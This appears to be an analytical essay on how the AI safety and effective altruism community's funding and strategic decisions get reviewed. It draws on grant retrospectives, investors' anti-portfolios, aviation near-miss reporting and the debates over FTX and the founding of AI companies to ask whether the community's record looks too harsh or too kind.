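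Suppose eight funders each make one grant in a new field, such as policy work, where half of all grants succeed. Four grants fail, and those funders leave the field believing that the success rate is close to zero. The other four carry on and gradually learn that it is about 50 per cent. The average estimate across all eight is then about 25 per cent. All eight learned sensibly from what they saw, but the remaining errors are all pessimistic. Denrell extends the theory to learners who try the disappointing option less often but don't abandon it.

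This suggests that lessons from failed grants deserve more suspicion than lessons from successful ones, because nobody goes back to test the former. For example, the funders who avoided policy projects before 2020 as too risky had few results that could show them otherwise. Similarly, an outsider put off effective altruism by the FTX scandal will probably read less about it afterwards, and so have fewer chances to find out if that judgment was too harsh.

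### A review of one fund's grants

The most direct remedy is to review every decision of a given kind, whether or not anything dramatic followed. The researcher Nuño Sempere did this for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers the grant rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so that every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

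| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 per cent of the money. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, which he found disappointing at first. He added that it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk, since a funder who hopes for a few large successes should expect many failures. There was little information on six of the grants, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if all six failed, to 74 per cent, if all six succeeded.

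He had tended to assume that grantees with no online presence had achieved nothing. When he followed up on some of them, he found that a number had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find, or hard for an outsider to assess. Anyone relying on a web search alone would have counted these successes as failures.

Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, aiming to get most of the value in a fifth of the time. He could compare the results with what the fund had hoped for, because the fund had published its reasoning. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement, for instance, explains how its members voted independently and then held a discussion to choose 21 grantees, who would receive a total of $875,150. Sempere still found some of the reasoning unclear, and suspected that the fund's members knew things they had not published.

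Outsiders can see only part of the review. Sempere wrote up each grant in a private document and shared it with some of the fund's current members, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish it because a negative verdict might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken one could harm a grantee disproportionately. The public version describes two grants. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere counted this as better than expected, but noted that views matter only if they lead to something else, such as new researchers. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and, according to its organiser, would not have lasted until 2020 without it.

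Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because he thought he had a conflict of interest. That was proper, but in a field this small, the people best able to judge a grant often have such conflicts.

The review's largest gap is that it covers only the applications the fund accepted, as the selective labels problem predicts. Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work did much better than the others, which suggests that people should prove themselves before they are paid. The finding may well be right, but the review can't show how many of the inexperienced applicants the fund rejected would have done well. Checking on the strongest rejected applicants after two years would need only the same web searches, and the fund could keep the names private. The check would show what those applicants did without the money, not what they would have done with it, but the fund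 could still learn something about its judgment from any who succeeded anyway.

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such a review. Readers cautioned him that the fund had changed so much by 2021 that his results might not apply to it. Reviews that have to wait years for results usually have this problem.

### Investors' lists of the deals they declined

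Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, publishes on its website an "anti-portfolio" of companies it could have backed and didn't, including Google and Facebook. *Learning from Omission Errors*, a draft paper on how people learn from rejected options, cites the list as an example of direct feedback on an investor's omissions, but only presumes that Bessemer learns from it. The list could easily mislead, because it contains famous successes and leaves out the thousands of companies that the firm was right to refuse. A partner who used it as a guide would conclude that the firm should say yes far more often.

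In the experiments in *Learning from Omission Errors*, participants repeatedly approved or rejected imaginary products whose features recurred, so they could learn which features sold. Those who saw only the results of the products they had approved learned nothing from their wrong rejections. When the researchers also revealed how the rejected products would have done, participants did learn from those mistakes, but they learned less from their bad approvals, apparently because they could absorb only so much information.

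In another version, participants found out about rejected products by watching a competitor. Those ahead of the competitor learned from the good products they had rejected, while those behind focused on their own bad approvals. According to the draft, trying to catch up can keep those who are behind from doing so. This may be relevant to a small AI safety funder, though nobody has tested it on one.

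A venture capitalist can learn that a refusal was a mistake because many other investors are looking at the same companies. A project that Coefficient Giving refuses is much less likely to find another backer and prove the refusal wrong, so the field's dependence on one funder makes it harder for that funder to detect its mistakes.

A funder whose aim isn't profit would also need to adapt the anti-portfolio. Bessemer can count it as a mistake whenever a company it refused became valuable. By that standard, Wei Dai's refusal to invest in Anthropic would be a mistake. A safety funder would have to list its reasons for each refusal, and people would still dispute whether some of the refusals were mistakes.

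### Near misses in aviation

Airlines have a better-tested way of learning from events that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction during the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

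The American government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes warnings and a searchable database. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA has received well over a million reports.

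Near misses matter because they are good outcomes that may have followed bad decisions. In the invented community, some of the 60 successes were presumably lucky. Outcome bias leads people to rate those decisions highly, and hardly anybody reviews them. A reporting system records near misses while those involved still remember what nearly happened. However, NASA warns that voluntary reports can't be used to estimate how common incidents are, because nobody knows what share of them people report. The reports have the same unknown *k* as the invented community's reviews.

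AI safety has no equivalent of aviation's confidential reporting system for its strategic decisions, and copying that system would be hard. Pilots report because reporting protects them from a regulator, but a charity trustee who nearly made a terrible decision needs protection from donors, colleagues and lawyers, which no single body can offer. Aviation also has thousands of similar flights a day, so a report about one approach helps the next crew to land there, whereas strategic decisions in AI safety are few and varied. A confidential collection of stories might still be useful for decisions that recur, such as checks on donors or on conflicts of interest.

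### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Reviews, lists and reports are written after the fact, when people have forgotten or revised their reasons. In *What just happened?* Ngo proposes that people making complicated decisions should state their cruxes beforehand. A crux is a belief without which the person would have decided differently. Afterwards they should either admit that events have disproved the belief or say publicly that their reasons have changed.

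Ngo's example is Anthropic. He argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that the company shouldn't advance capabilities, safety researchers and Anthropic's own staff could have responded much more easily when it began to do so. Ngo wants individuals to make these statements, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's promise. He hopes people will consider how honestly someone has accounted for past decisions before working for or funding that person. He doesn't want a tribunal to enforce the statements, since he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough.

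The proposal dates from 2026 and has no results yet, but older cases resemble it. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the OpenAI grant, so critics seven years later could judge the grant by those reasons instead of guessing at them. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy was also an advance statement, though by a company rather than an individual. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, anyone could compare the old text with the new.

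That second case also shows a drawback of advance statements, since nobody could make the same comparison for companies that had never promised a pause. Such statements make the people who issue them easier to criticize, so unless funders and employers reward the practice, careful people will draw criticism that careless people avoid. People can also protect themselves by choosing cruxes too vague to be proven false. "Our work will help make AI go well" commits nobody to anything, whereas "we will stop if no outside group has used our tests within three years" can be checked on a known date.

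A deadline like that would help most with quiet failures. If the people behind the 2024 plans had written down what they expected to see by the middle of 2026, that date would have prompted a review. A funder could do the same for a project it rejects by recording what it thinks the project would achieve and checking two years later.

A group that holds back a dangerous idea can't publish its reasons, but it could leave a dated, sealed note with someone whom both it and its funder trust, and have it opened once others have published the idea. With such a note, ACS could have shown a funder in late 2023 what its members had kept to themselves. The note would prove that they had the idea, but the funder would still have to decide how valuable their silence was.

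Ngo partly follows his own proposal. He has said he thinks research is reliably valuable when it seeks deep scientific understanding and honest people do it, and he has asked readers to tell him if he judges others more strictly than himself. He promises to discuss his own mistakes in later instalments. Ngo says that almost none of the people who most influenced the field have published a retrospective, apart from Christiano and, to a lesser extent, Irving. He names Yudkowsky and Karnofsky among those who haven't.

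## Does the record make the community look worse or better than it was?

Nobody has yet measured how often the AI safety community's decisions are reviewed. A donor deciding whether to fund the community, or a minister deciding whether to take its advice, must therefore guess whether the record makes it look worse or better than it was. Reasonable cases can be made that the record is too harsh, too favorable, or about right. These cases start from much the same facts and differ mainly on who caused what and which mistakes matter most.

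### The case that the record is too harsh

The argument has four premises.

1. Critics examine the community's failures more often than its successes.
2. Many of the neglected successes are real.
3. The community brought them about.
4. People judge the community's decisions in general by the few they have heard of.

If all four are true, the community's reputation is worse than its judgment deserves.

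Newspapers seem to prefer covering the community's failures. This preference is weaker inside the community, because organisations publicise their own achievements and members such as Scott Alexander collect them. It is also unclear how many people judge the whole community by its famous cases. Few members of the public seem to connect effective altruism with FTX, so journalists and people who follow AI are more likely to generalise in this way than everybody else.

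More serious doubts concern whether the successes are real and whether the community caused them. *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026) praised the community's foresight, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that AI might have developed in much the same way without the community. The reader, who admitted to knowing little about the field, pointed out that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had made hostile machines a familiar idea decades ago. They also argued that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued their warnings about AI anyway, and that companies would have studied what happens inside their models because customers don't want a black box. The reader couldn't name a breakthrough by MIRI, which had existed for 25 years, or by Redwood Research, another safety group, which had existed for five.

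One commenter answered the point about customers by comparing citation counts for each company's recent interpretability papers with a watchdog's rating of the company's safety. The commenter expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to come out ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI far ahead of everyone else, on almost any definition of interpretability. The community helped to start those three companies. If customers' wishes explained the research, rivals with similar customers should have done about as much of it. However, the commenter called the search crude, and Google DeepMind publishes a great deal on most subjects.

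Another defender counted better-staffed government institutes, independent testers such as METR, training programmes and policy campaigns as successes. A critic objected that these are only steps towards safer AI, and that the sceptic had doubted whether such steps make AI safer. The defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is fair, but it means that all these successes are provisional.

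The same defender said that effective altruism's name is so unpopular in some places that it's better if people don't connect a success with the movement. Following this advice means deliberately hiding successes, which supports the complaint about neglect but also means that outsiders have to take those successes on trust.

The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of press coverage than as a defence of the community's judgment, because the decisions newspapers ignore include failures as well as successes.

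### The case that the record is too kind

The argument that the record makes the community look better than it was starts from the decisions that changed the world most. For years, people in the community barely criticised the founding of the AI companies. Insiders have written most of the history, and the people who list the successes are usually the ones who claim credit for them. On this view, the focus on FTX has spared the community a worse embarrassment over more consequential decisions.

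Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that two decades of warnings had brought about what the advocates feared. He compared the advocates to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-fired power stations. Besides the founders and the early money, he blamed recruitment. From 2015 to 2022, he wrote, leaders of effective altruism invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at the movement's conferences, which supplied the companies with a substantial share of their best researchers. He predicted that lobbying would backfire in the same way, because a government that believes AI is the key to the future will develop it for military use, as the United States has done with other powerful technologies.

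Landau-Taylor also says the harm was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they thought raising awareness would help when it might inspire people to speed up AI. He writes that both already knew the objection and agreed this could happen, and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh it. This is one man's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, and he admits he had imagined a race between governments, while the actual race began between American companies. But if he remembers correctly, the community's leaders can't say nobody had thought of the danger.

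The complaint that critics stayed away is less true than it was. Even before his essay, Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused people who warn of extinction of being among the industry's biggest champions. Since then, Hao, Mallaby and Ngo have written at length about the community's part in the race. But this criticism came too late to help people such as a researcher deciding in 2018 whether to join OpenAI.

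Some decisions have still received little attention. For example, a former OpenAI researcher has written that when the board dismissed Altman, several senior safety researchers pushed hard for his return because they feared losing their influence. These researchers may have helped defeat the directors, but critics have examined their conduct far less closely than the directors' mistakes.

Landau-Taylor and Ngo are among the community's harshest critics, though both are former insiders of a kind. Landau-Taylor was an active member of LessWrong from 2012 to about 2016 and says he could write his account only because he saw events first-hand. Matthews went the other way, from sceptical journalist to employee of the field's largest funder. Almost everybody who knows enough to write this history has had some tie to the people in it. These ties may affect what writers cover more than their tone.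 Ngo, for example, left out MIRI's plan to build an AI itself.

Critics also list the community's successes. Landau-Taylor's evidence of its power includes the career of Jason Matheny, a longtime effective altruist who became head of RAND, the American research institute, and a $10.5 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to RAND in 2023 for work on AI governance. A supporter would count both as achievements. When hostile and friendly writers agree that the community gained influence, the influence is probably real, though they disagree about whether it did any good.

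### How the community answered Landau-Taylor

Ben Pace (2025) shared the essay on LessWrong and called it the best sociological account he had seen of a decade's efforts to reduce the risk. Several readers marked their disagreement. Pace asked for links to comparable accounts and said he couldn't easily think of any. If he was right, nobody had written a better general account of the community's strategy more than nine years after OpenAI was founded, which supports the view that scrutiny came late.

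Most of the objections concerned the community's current plans. Landau-Taylor had assumed that people who want to slow AI down are hoping for wiser governments, which he thought foolish because American institutions are getting worse. Several readers answered that they want time for technical research, which accumulates even while governments decline. Another said that most of the policy groups Landau-Taylor named are not seeking a pause, but work on matters such as transparency and the groundwork for international agreements.

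Readers also disputed his prediction about governments. One argued that soldiers and officials are more used to thinking about enemies than people in Silicon Valley are, and less inclined to move fast and break things. Another argued that a government that began to care about both safety and capability could multiply the roughly $0.1 billion spent on AI safety many times over, but not the $200 billion spent on making AI more capable. That is a good point about what a government could do, but it gives little reason to think a government worried about its rivals would choose safety.

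Landau-Taylor's history drew less criticism. A volunteer who welcomes newcomers to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, attacked his account of PauseAI's aims and accused him of doing no basic research, but found his outline of the community's past generally accurate.

Several of the people McLean interviewed considered the community's neglect of politics a mistake. One reader replied that, until two or three years before, the community had mostly stayed away from governments because it worried about military interest. If the reader is right, some of the neglect was restraint, and Landau-Taylor was criticising the community for giving it up. Another reader had avoided posting about AI for similar reasons and doubted having accomplished much, but added, "at least I didn't help OpenAI happen".

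The essay also describes a failure that few outsiders know about. The early rationalists believed that training in clear thinking would make them unusually competent at everything, and they set up the Center for Applied Rationality to develop the methods. According to Landau-Taylor, the training didn't have that effect, and by about 2017 they had given up the idea that it would equip them to guide society. He gives them credit for changing their minds. This matters for the record because the idea had been one reason to trust the community with power.

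### The case that the record is about right

A defender of the present balance could say that attention should follow the size of the harm, the responsibility of the people involved and the chance of learning something. FTX cost its customers billions, the directors who dismissed Altman caused a week of chaos, and in both cases it is clear who made the decisions. A refused grant or an abandoned plan usually ranks lower on all three criteria.

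The objection to judging cases by the size of the harm is that Bankman-Fried caused the largest losses at FTX. If attention followed the harm that the community itself may have caused, the AI companies would always have received the most. Responsibility is often clear only after an investigation, so using it to decide what to investigate favours cases that have already been examined. The community could probably learn more from the complaints by Alameda staff in 2018 than from the grants of 2022, but the complaints led to no public findings.

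The defender's best remaining argument is the moral view, held by many people, that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two drives to save five people from drowning. On one, the driver passes somebody else who needs help and doesn't stop. On the other, somebody is trapped on a narrow road and the driver can get through only by running them over. Most people think the first driver may carry on and the second may not, although in both cases carrying on means that five people live and one dies. Foot argued that a person's right not to be harmed by others is stronger than their claim to others' help.

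James Rachels argued against Foot's distinction between doing harm and allowing it, using two cases that differ only in this respect. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom to do the same, sees the child slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels concluded that Jones is no better than Smith. The cases are persuasive partly because both men have a murderous motive, so they don't show that doing harm and allowing it are equally bad when people mean well. Someone can reasonably accept Foot's distinction, which leaves the question of what it would justify.

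Foot's distinction between harming and failing to help would not justify examining failed grants more closely than refusals. When Alder, the imaginary foundation, wastes $2 million on a laboratory that closes, it harms hardly anyone in Foot's sense. It fails to help, just as Birch does by refusing a good project. The distinction also doesn't support putting FTX first, since the community accepted gifts and lent Bankman-Fried some respectability, but he took the deposits. Members who built more powerful AI played a more direct part in whatever harm that turns out to have done. So a critic who applied the distinction consistently would give less attention to FTX and more to the AI companies.

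The distinction also doesn't justify ignoring omissions. Foot thought we have a duty to help, though a weaker one than the duty not to harm, and a foundation that exists to give money away has more of that duty than a passer-by. Someone who thinks harmful acts are three times as bad as harmful omissions could defend reviewing the acts three times as often when the damage is equal. In the previous section's invented community, reviewers looked at harmful acts 25 times as often as harmful omissions. Even a mistake that deserves little blame can be worth reviewing in order to understand it.

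### Being right about AI and acting well on it

The community's forecasts succeeded, and people have noticed. After attending an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, Matthews wrote in Vox that speculation about AI threatened to distract the movement from poor people and animals. Eleven years later he calls that plainly wrong, and says he now trusts the people who predicted powerful AI "much, much more". He discloses that he works for Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, so he has a stake in the community's reputation.

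Matthews's examples are mostly short-range forecasts. At the end of 2024, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that he found very accurate, though they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which struck many readers as wild, projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure higher, at $650 billion to $700 billion.

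Landau-Taylor, by contrast, thinks nobody has a sound method for predicting when superhuman AI will arrive. Both could be right, since forecasting next year's spending takes a different skill. The longer-range forecasts have a more mixed record. The forum sceptic once thought the date for general AI in Cotra's 2020 report was ludicrously early, while Yudkowsky thought it was too late and blamed the report for misleading funders. Ngo writes that events have borne out Christiano's expectation of gradual progress rather than Yudkowsky's of a sudden leap.

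Matthews's evidence is also selective, but in the community's favor. He names three people from the 2015 conference who went on to prominent careers in AI, and says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. He concedes that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, were badly wrong about a lot. Scoring the community's forecasts fairly would require counting all of them, just as Sempere's review needed to cover every grant, not only the successful ones.

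Even a perfect forecast would not show that people acted well on it. Someone who believes powerful AI is coming soon could take that as a reason to prepare for it, to campaign against it, or to build it before somebody worse does. Matthews claims only that the people he met were right to take AI seriously, and notes that they disagreed about what to do. He calls their later work "incredibly impactful", which readers can easily take to mean "good". One of the three, Chris Olah, co-founded Anthropic, and people disagree about that company's effect on the world.

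Credit for correct predictions seems to have spread to actions. Ngo says in *What just happened?* that Christiano's accurate predictions and thoughtfulness led people to trust OpenAI's research and strategy because he worked there, even though he had opposed part of that strategy. A commenter on Matthews's post argued that people should extend their new trust to researchers who take the possible consciousness of AI systems seriously. Those researchers may deserve it, but a good record of predicting how fast AI improves is weak evidence about whether AI systems feel anything.

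The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, suggests that being right made matters worse. People who saw early that language models would reliably improve as they got bigger could assure investors that enormous sums would pay off. He contrasts them with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s. Szilard kept his findings quiet, urged colleagues to do the same, and pressed for an American bomb only when he feared a German one. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists in Paris published their results in 1939 despite Szilard's appeals. Henryaj admits that AI might have developed the same way whatever the community did.

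Foresight also raises the standard for judging a decision. People who in 2015 didn't expect AI to become powerful can hardly be blamed for failing to see what founding an AI company might lead to, but those who did expect it and had heard the objection about races knew enough to ask. The better the community's forecasts look, the harder it is to excuse what the companies led to as an honest surprise.

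### What the answer depends on

Much of the disagreement over credit and blame comes from applying different standards to successes and failures.

| | Blame for any harm that members helped to cause | Blame only for harm that would not have happened without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit for any good that members helped to do** | Large successes and large failures | The community looks its best |
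| **Credit only for good that would not have happened without them** | The community looks its worst | Smaller successes and smaller failures |

The record looks best to someone who counts whatever effective altruists funded or did, as Alexander does, but accepts the argument of RLHF's defenders that something like ChatGPT was coming anyway. It looks worst to someone who agrees with Landau-Taylor that the community is responsible for early investment in DeepMind, which other investors might have supplied, but thinks customers' demands would have produced interpretability anyway. The standard for credit should match the standard for blame. If AI would have gone much the same way without the movement, as the forum sceptic suspects, then the movement neither saved the world nor started the race. Another reader in that discussion thought the stronger criticism was that the community had made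 the race start earlier and go faster, but the two criticisms can't both be wholly true.

How much blame the community deserves also depends on how much power it had. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, goes through six struggles at OpenAI, from Musk's departure to the company's attempt to free itself from its non-profit parent. By its count, the people concerned with safety won only the first and the last. In the last, former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general applied pressure, and the non-profit kept a special power over safety. Losing most of these struggles reduces the community's blame for what OpenAI later did, but it doesn't excuse helping to create the company.

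People also disagree about how much the largest failures should count. FTX did lasting damage inside the community as well as outside it. An employee of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, says that litigation over FTX kept its chief executive from leading much for nine months. But if the community brought forward a catastrophe, the AI companies outweigh everything else on the record, and if AI goes well they may be the community's greatest achievement. They may also fund unrelated good works. One reader of Matthews's post estimated that the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80 per cent of their wealth were worth about $37.8 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given in total, though the money depends on Anthropic keeping its value.

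Nobody can settle this question until it is clear how AI turns out. People will then be tempted to judge the founding of Anthropic by that outcome, just as students in one study rated the same decision to operate lower when the patient died. Judgments written beforehand will be useful because the outcome could not have influenced them.

The record misleads different audiences in different ways. A journalist who knows the community through FTX and the OpenAI board probably thinks worse of its judgment in those two cases than the evidence warrants, and may have heard little about the rest. Members of the community tend to judge its decisions about the AI companies too favorably, because they had friends, jobs and grants at stake while the important choices were still open.

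Officials could come away thinking too little or too much of the community. They read the same headlines as everybody else, but some also take advice from people who came out of the community, who will naturally mention its accurate forecasts. Mistaking good forecasting for good judgment could do the most damage among officials. An official who learns that the community foresaw the power of AI may trust its advice to be careful, or may conclude, as Musk and Altman did, that the sensible response is to build it first.
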